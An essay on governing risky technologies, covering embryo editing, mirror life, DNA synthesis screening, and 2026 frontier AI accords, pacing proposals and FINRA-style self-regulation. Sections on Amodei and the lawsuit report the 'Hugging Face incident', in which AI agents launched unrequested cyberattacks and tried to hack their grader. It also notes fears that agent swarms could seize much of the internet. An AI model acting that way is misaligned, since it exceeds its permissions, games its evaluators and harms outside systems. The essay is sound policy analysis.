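In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 so that they would resist HIV. There were safer ways to protect them from infection, and his data suggested that the edits had not worked as intended.

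Several scientists in the United States had known about the project or suspected it. They included Stephen Quake, Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut at Stanford, Michael Deem at Rice University, and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello at the University of Massachusetts. Some of them urged He not to go ahead, and Quake told him to get proper ethical approval. But nobody warned the public, because some thought they had talked him out of it or felt bound by confidentiality, and there was no obvious authority to tell. A Stanford review later cleared its three professors of wrongdoing.

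He also escaped the usual pressures. He had founded biotechnology companies and, according to Chinese investigators, raised the money for the project himself and used a forged ethics approval. No major journal published his paper, but he announced the births on YouTube. He seems to have expected the acclaim that the pioneers of in vitro fertilization eventually received. Instead his colleagues condemned him almost unanimously, but by then the twins had been born. Baltimore called the episode "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

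The state punished He Jiankui. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred implanting edited embryos but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practicing medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

### Mirror life

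Mirror life would consist of organisms built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Many biological molecules have a "handedness", like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. No mirror organism exists. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize one, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Researchers who had wanted to build mirror cells were among those who warned of the danger. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told the journalist Carl Zimmer (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They write that most of them were skeptical of the danger at first, and they conclude that nobody should create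 mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerges that doing so would be safe.

They want funders to refuse any project that aims to make mirror bacteria, and they also want to restrict a few key precursors. They recommend no new limits on most research with individual mirror molecules, some of which make useful drugs. Such a narrow norm is easy to follow, because most scientists lose nothing by it and the few who wanted to make mirror bacteria can get most of the expected benefits in other ways.

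The history gives less support to the idea that researchers see dangers early. In *Opening remarks* to a US National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* that warned about mirror organisms' resistance to attack from normal life. No one carried out a thorough risk assessment for about three decades afterwards. Meanwhile, the European Union, the United States and China funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

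Support for the norm spread quickly after 2024. Nearly a hundred experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and agreed that mirror life should not be created. More meetings followed that fall, including one in Washington where participants discussed how to involve the public, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. In February 2026 the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. A month later the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended international "red lines".

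These endorsements are not fully independent of one another. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the 2024 warning, organized the Paris conference with the Institut Pasteur and asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. It also provides the secretariat for an international group drafting policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. That group has members from several Chinese institutions, which should help get its advice followed outside the West.

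Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak and that some common antibiotics should still work. According to a UK government analysis, the mismatch might also make mirror bacteria worse at causing disease, and nobody knows how the two effects would balance out. These doubts are a good reason to do more research on mirror molecules, but a much weaker reason to build the organism, since a mistake could be irreversible and the benefits seem small.

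Scientists find it harder to agree on where research should stop. Some want to rule out a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, while others see it as a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. Scientists and policy experts have also discussed using the Biological Weapons Convention and limiting the mirror DNA that companies may sell, an extension of the screening many DNA suppliers already do.

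Funders have done more than legislatures so far. Several in the United States have said they will not fund research aimed at mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on possible misuse. On July 20, 2026, the White House went further with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bars federal money for several kinds of dangerous research. A footnote extends the ban to the creation of mirror organisms. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

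The new policy came 19 months after the warning in *Science*, a little faster than the 23 months between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines. It has much the same gap as those guidelines, because institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favored stricter control of risky pathogen research, said the wider policy was so vague that it could turn out either too loose or too strict.

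### Governance coordinating committees

The people who knew about He's plans had nowhere obvious to report them, and no one followed up on the early warnings about mirror life. In 2015, the law professor Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed creating a governance coordinating committee for each major emerging technology, which might help with both problems. They made the proposal in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

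The committee would track every rule, code and voluntary program that applied to its technology, and look for gaps and contradictions. It would bring together scientists, companies, regulators and advocacy groups, without requiring them to reach a consensus, and publish what it found. When it found a serious gap, it would first look for a solution in soft law. If that was impossible or inadequate, it would recommend legislation. Marchant and Wallach thought the prospect of clumsier regulation might persuade an industry to accept a voluntary scheme.

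Scientists who agreed on a limit could bring it to government through the committee, which would check whether grants covered all the relevant laboratories and then ask an agency or Congress to deal with any laboratories they didn't cover. The committee could also hear from the public before the limit became policy, which Asilomar did not do.

The committee's weak points are its funding and authority. The nearest precedent was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which collected safety research and ran a public guide to good practice. It relied mainly on companies that paid $50,000 a year, which made some advocacy groups reluctant to take part. Marchant and Wallach suggested funding the committee with public money, a foundation or a mix, like the Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund together. They left open how to choose the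 committee's members and whom it would answer to.

They also gave the committee no power to compel anyone. Someone could have called it about He Jiankui in 2018, but it would have needed the Chinese authorities to stop him. They recommended starting with a pilot in a field where people hadn't yet settled on their opinions, such as AI or synthetic biology, and Wallach and Marchant (2018) developed the idea for AI and robotics in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund now does some of the same work for mirror life, but it already has a position on the question, so it can't be the neutral broker they had in mind.

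### When peer norms hold

Peer norms seem to hold best under four conditions. The first is that few people can do the work, which makes a violation easier to notice. The second is that those people share a training, so they tend to read the evidence of danger in the same way and care what the others think. The third is that the same funders pay most of them and can make following the norm a condition of employment. The fourth is that little commercial money is at stake, so nobody else is offering to pay for the forbidden work.

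| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Embryo editing, 2018 | Mirror life, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A small number of laboratories | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Nobody yet; few laboratories are close |
| Training | Mostly molecular biology | Biology, medicine and business | Mostly synthetic biology and chemistry |
| Main funders | Public agencies | Public agencies, clinics and investors | Public agencies and foundations |
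| Commercial stakes | Low | High | Low for organisms, higher for molecules |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but commercial money probably does the most damage because it weakens the other controls. Investors can replace a lost grant with their own money, and customers don't care whether a journal accepted the paper. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, seven years after nearly the whole field had condemned He Jiankui.

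Frontier AI has few leading developers, and their researchers have similar training. But investors and customers pay for the work, and a company can replace an engineer who refuses to build something. Some AI companies have proposed limits on what models should be able to do, but outside scientists cannot hold them to those limits by withholding grants.

Favorable conditions can also disappear quickly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects further progress to make mirror life cheaper and allow more people to attempt it. Commercial interest in recombinant DNA developed in less than two years. In July 1974, Boyer signed the letter asking for a pause. In April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines, he co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

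## The case for companies and private standards leading

Once a technology makes money, most people who understand it work for companies, as happened with genetic engineering after Genentech and with frontier AI almost from the start. Supporters of company leadership think these experts should write the first rules, through trade groups and standards bodies, because nobody else knows enough to write good ones quickly.

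### Why private rules might work better

Private rules are easy to change. Gary Marchant argued in an article for the Carnegie Council that people can experiment with soft law, keep what works and abandon what doesn't. Governments seldom do this with regulations. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer 2022) cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never changed and another 17 percent had changed only once. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since a rule against selling spoiled meat doesn't need regular revision the way a rule about AI models does.

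Private rules can also apply across borders without a treaty. American law mostly applies only within the United States, but a drug company in Boston can refuse to buy from any supplier in the world that doesn't meet a standard. A supplier that wants the contract then has to meet it.

Mistakes might also do less damage when companies set the standards. Marchant thinks legislatures often pass laws before anyone understands the problem or agrees on a solution, and a bad statute can last for decades. A company can drop a bad standard in an afternoon, although it can drop a good one just as quickly if following it becomes expensive.

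Marchant found that, among programs whose rules no court enforces, the more effective ones had a credible indirect way to punish violators and that people saw them as legitimate. Customers and insurers can impose the punishment. Some standards need little enforcement because companies want their products to work with everyone else's. Marchant admits that AI is harder, since following some guidelines means giving up profits, for example by not manipulating users.

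Hagemann, Skees and Thierer, in *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, argue that soft law is already the main way the United States governs new technology. They look mostly at self-driving cars, drones, internet-connected devices and medical technology. Soft law's wide use doesn't show that it works. Mistakes with these technologies are also fairly easy to contain and correct. When a self-driving car crashes, the harm is local and visible, and the company can fix the software before the next trip, whereas nobody can fix an engineered virus before it does more harm.

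### Leaving harm to the courts

Thierer has also promoted a more radical idea, "permissionless innovation". By default, anyone could release a new product without asking the government first. If the product hurt someone, the victim could sue, and agencies could order recalls or punish fraud. The threat of damages would keep companies careful, and courts would judge actual harm, whereas a regulator who approves products in advance has to guess at it.

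The threat of lawsuits gives AI companies some reason to be careful. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what people now call the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI faces a class action over the breach, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. Anthropic has warned investors in its share prospectus that it too could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

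But a lawsuit works only if the victim can prove who caused the harm and the defendant can afford to pay for it. In a pandemic, both conditions could fail. No company has enough money to compensate millions of families, so once the damages exceed what it can pay, further deaths cost it nothing more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

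Thierer still accepts limits in advance where the harm would be, among other things, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, and he thinks "existential risks" need more immediate regulatory attention. The worst risks of synthetic biology and frontier AI seem to meet this test. The presumption in favor of free innovation is therefore much stronger for ordinary software than for dangerous emerging technologies.

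### DNA synthesis screening

Screening DNA orders is probably the best example of a private standard for a dangerous technology. DNA synthesis companies build DNA molecules from genetic sequences that customers send them, then ship the molecules to the customers. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research. But scientists have assembled whole viruses from synthetic DNA, so the companies are well placed to stop someone who wants to assemble a dangerous one.

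In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. An order goes through roughly these steps:

1. Software compares the sequence, and the proteins it could produce, with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins.
2. If there is a match, an expert looks at it. Many matches turn out to be harmless, because dangerous microbes share a lot of genes with safe relatives.
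3. The company checks who the customer is, where the customer works and whether the name appears on government sanctions lists. For a worrying sequence, it also asks what the DNA is for.
4. If the answers aren't good enough, the company refuses the order and can alert the authorities. It keeps its records for at least eight years.

This history fits the argument for company leadership quite well. The companies knew which checks they could run without delaying every order, and they had a protocol a year before the US government published its first guidance. The protocol applied to members in several countries from the start, and the companies have since revised it.

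The consortium itself estimated several years ago that its members had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Even if that is correct, market share is a poor measure of safety, because a person with bad intentions can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also costs money, especially for expert reviewers' time, so a company that skips it can charge less.

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for making synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, which includes biosecurity screening. Universities anywhere can now require it in their purchasing contracts, and auditors can check suppliers against it. But companies can still ignore it if their customers don't ask for it.

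Published tests of the system have had mixed results. In 2024 researchers from MIT reported that 36 of 38 providers had shipped them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported a weakness in several screening programs. They had warned the developers privately, and the developers had fixed most of it before publication. The updated programs caught about 97 percent of the most worrying sequences. The Microsoft case favors private rules, since an agency could hardly have changed a regulation so discreetly. The MIT result suggests that having a protocol does not ensure that a provider will catch a dangerous order.

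Governments have taken some steps toward compulsory screening, but as of early 2026 neither the United States, the European Union nor Britain had a law in force that made every provider screen. A 2024 White House framework would have required scientists with federal grants to buy DNA from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for providers. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024.

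Some companies that already screen have asked for a law requiring all companies to do so, because their cheaper rivals would then have to pay for screening too. Companies wrote the first rule in this field, but they may need a government to extend it to the rest of the industry.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an AI trade group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on safety testing and funds outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the Forum doesn't decide which models its members may release.

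Trump's "morally binding" accord of September 29, 2026 is a more ambitious attempt at company leadership. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and it is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should set up:

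1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

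The board committee could be more important than it sounds. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company apparently had the inside knowledge that supporters of private rules value, and failed to act on it. A committee that hears directly from the safety staff and an outside auditor would make such warnings harder to ignore. But its members would still be company directors, who have a duty to shareholders.

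Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason for not legislating. He said technological progress had made an earlier House task force's ideas obsolete. The task force had reported less than two years before. This is a clear example of the pacing problem, although Johnson also said that consensus was elusive.

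The accord's supporters disagree about what it is for. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

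The signers also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards, and the text leaves room for later laws. Since then, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access like that of employees. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed another voluntary document, the Dumfries House Principles, along with Microsoft, which had not signed the White House accord. Its ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse recounts in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Signing a second set of principles is much easier than giving outside evaluators that kind of access, so Anthropic's step is better evidence that the accord's ideas can work. But Amodei had promised it before the accord, so little of the credit belongs to the accord.

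### What five AI companies ask of government

Companies themselves are mostly not the strongest supporters of company leadership. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers.

| Company | What should happen before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, with random assignment to companies |
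| OpenAI | A federal center tests models; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits |
| Google | Developers certify major new models to an industry-funded body that government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | A regulator licenses models, and also the data centers that train them | Testing as part of the license |
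| Meta | No review, but companies share partly trained models and lend staff to the government | None mentioned |

Microsoft's position comes from a 2023 document, so it may be out of date. Meta is the clear exception. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. His statement doesn't mention outside audits, although he signed an accord that calls for them.

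The other four want a public role partly because governments know things companies don't. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law points out that only the government has classified intelligence, along with particular expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. This weakens the claim that companies should lead because of their inside knowledge. An AI company knows its model best, but it may not know which of the model's answers would help a weapons program.

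Self-interest could explain Anthropic's call for a federal agency, as it could OpenAI's support for a federal safety law. But the agency Anthropic is asking for could stop its own products, which would be odd if it wanted regulation only to protect its sales.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In 2023 he had dismissed the idea of a pause because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. By 2026 he thought researchers could make good use of even an extra year or two.

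Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he worried could move faster than people could control. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The agents did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

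His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
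3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they can verify it.

The order makes sense because a company's promise to go slowly is worth little if outsiders can't see whether the company is keeping it. A company can take the first step alone, but Amodei concedes that parts of the second are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wanted the law to be a minimum that states could exceed.

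Amodei still thinks companies can raise one another's standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a form of private enforcement, since the companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might just say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic can lead on safety only by racing toward more powerful AI, which pushes its competitors to go faster too.

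Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the limits, though it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had already asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

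### Pachocki's limit on capability

In his first essay, Amodei proposed limits on speed but didn't specify a number. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies might choose one using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on.

A model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its score, called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln(2), or about 0.69.

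*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent and GPT-4 about 40 percent. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

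Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have a specific new way to monitor their models. They would then agree on the next limit. The new method could, for example, replace today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. Perplexity is attractive because it might reveal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Ordinary benchmarks can't do this, and models often master them within months.

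Companies can't directly compare their scores, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models each have a total score of 100 on a passage, where lower is better. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their averages are 1.0 and 0.77, and the second looks far more capable than it is. Companies could fix this by averaging over letters instead of tokens, but they would also have to test on the same text. OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. If it published that code for others to use, the code would soon end up in somebody's training data.

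Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan raised a more basic problem in a reply on December 4, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A limit on perplexity alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, but companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

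Kaplan's objection seems right if perplexity is the only measurement, but Pachocki allowed for others. A bigger problem is that OpenAI would measure its own models on its own secret code, and its essays name no outside body to check the result. An independent evaluator with its own secret text could make the scores comparable and hard to cheat on. Kaplan's post does propose evaluators inside the labs.

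OpenAI has shown that a company can stop by itself. Its leaders wrote that it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." Because of that disadvantage, a company that stops would want its rivals to stop at the same point, but an agreement between rivals raises antitrust issues.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting how much they sell, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

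An agreement among AI companies to delay better models looks like an agreement to limit what they sell. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Good intentions may not protect the companies much. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is dangerous, which is roughly what supporters of a pause believe.

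Antitrust law has good reasons to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An AI safety agreement could go wrong in the same way if the companies agreed that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard before the others.

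Sharing safety research carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to hold back products. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks the agencies to restore an old safe harbor for sharing information. The Mercatus Center wants them to judge a collaboration by whether it hurts consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. That test would protect a shared database of dangerous prompts, but an agreement to pause could easily fail it.

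In September 2026 the lawmakers behind the three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026), but their statement doesn't protect anyone from a federal antitrust suit. Each company can lawfully pause on its own, or companies can lobby together for a law that makes them all pause, since the courts generally protect joint lobbying.

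Congress could also write an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies an antitrust defense for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements, and federal officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Before such an agreement can take effect, the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

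## The case for private rule-writers under government supervision

Rival companies that agree on safety rules face less antitrust risk if Congress authorizes the arrangement and a federal agency supervises it. American stockbrokers have worked this way since the late 1930s. A private body writes rules that every brokerage must follow, and an agency can reject or change them. In 2026 several people proposed a similar body for frontier AI, hoping to combine the companies' knowledge with the force of law.

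### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Among other things, its rules cover how brokers treat customers, what records they keep and how they watch for money laundering.

Nearly every firm that trades securities for customers has to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a rule can escape it only by leaving the business. Thomas argues that mandatory membership protects careful firms because their careless rivals have to meet the same standard. And since Congress wrote the system into law, FINRA can coordinate competitors' conduct without exposing them to antitrust suits.

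FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA also collects fines, which could give it a financial motive to punish firms. FINRA (2026) says it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them.

Twelve public governors and ten industry governors sit on FINRA's board. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. The firms elect some of the industry governors. Candidates the nominating committee didn't choose can get on the ballot by collecting enough petitions, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

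The public majority resulted from a scandal. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices to at least a quarter of a dollar, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police the market and that dealers had too much influence over the association. The SEC made the association give outsiders a large share of the seats.

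On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board and allow industry governors to outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that it no longer has the old conflict of interest, because its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006. The request is awkward for people who want to copy FINRA, since many of them rely on a public majority to prevent capture.

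Minor or uncontroversial changes to FINRA's rules take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Major changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months, although the law allows the SEC up to 240 days. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative.

To enforce the rules, FINRA inspects firms and investigates complaints. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

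FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. A consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved the label, though it works for securities lawyers and may not be neutral. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from inside a member firm for years. The SEC missed it too, despite several tips, so a government supervisor won't necessarily catch what the private body misses.

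Thomas replies that the SEC has repeatedly compared this model with others and found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC isn't a neutral judge, since without FINRA it would have to do much of the work itself. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, is more cautious, concluding from finance that bodies like FINRA can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

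### The 2026 proposals for AI

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an AI version in April 2026. Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's rule-writer. Every company above a certain size would have to join, and each would get a seat on the board.

By July Thomas had changed parts of this plan. He now wanted the companies to elect the industry governors, so that no single firm could easily push rules that favored it, and he wanted two or three more independent governors than industry ones. He had also dropped the idea of a new agency, which could take years to set up, and instead proposed building the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if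 the industry's response was inadequate. Thomas thinks that without that threat, companies would write only the minimum the statute required.

In June Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's April article. FARO's audits would be fairly gentle at first. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to problems before a report became final, and the reports would stay confidential. Google also suggests that FARO might write the capability test that decides which companies must join. Thomas gives that job to the supervisor because existing members would have an incentive to set the test in their own favor, and this is clearly safer.

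Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on July 14, under which companies would submit frontier models for testing at least 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved useful, the government could require them for any model released in the United States. People who seldom agree praised the plan, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and David Sacks. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical reasons for a voluntary start but wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. His request seems reasonable, since the companies being tested would have an incentive to say that the tests weren't ready.

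Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan aimed to satisfy both AI companies, which disliked the government's improvised restrictions on new models, and Wall Street firms, which worried about cyberattacks. It was unclear what the regulator would test or who would pay for it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

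| | Thomas (July) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | New agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another department | Federal government, agency unspecified | SEC in the July reports, a Treasury official by September |
| Board | Independent majority | Independent and industry members, balance unspecified | Independent experts and open-source representatives, probably companies too | Not public |
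| Before a release | Model must pass the body's safety tests | Company attests that it followed its own framework and suitable standards | Body tests the model for 30 days | Not public |
| Compulsory | Yes | Yes, for developers of frontier models | Later, if the tests work | Not public |

As of early December 2026, none of these bodies existed. Hassabis had hoped his would be running by the end of the year. In July, Bessent's plan was with the White House chief of staff, and President Trump had not yet reviewed it. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed the Joint Commitment with the AI companies, and in October he set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

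The task force may still produce something like FINRA. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) predicted that he would let the companies that signed the accord form a self-regulatory organization, and that the government would offer voluntary guidance and decide later whether it needed any powers over the organization. At least at first, such a body would lack most of what makes FINRA's rules binding.

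The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The following week, Clayton said recommendations would come soon but wouldn't promise a date (杨, 2026, *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*).

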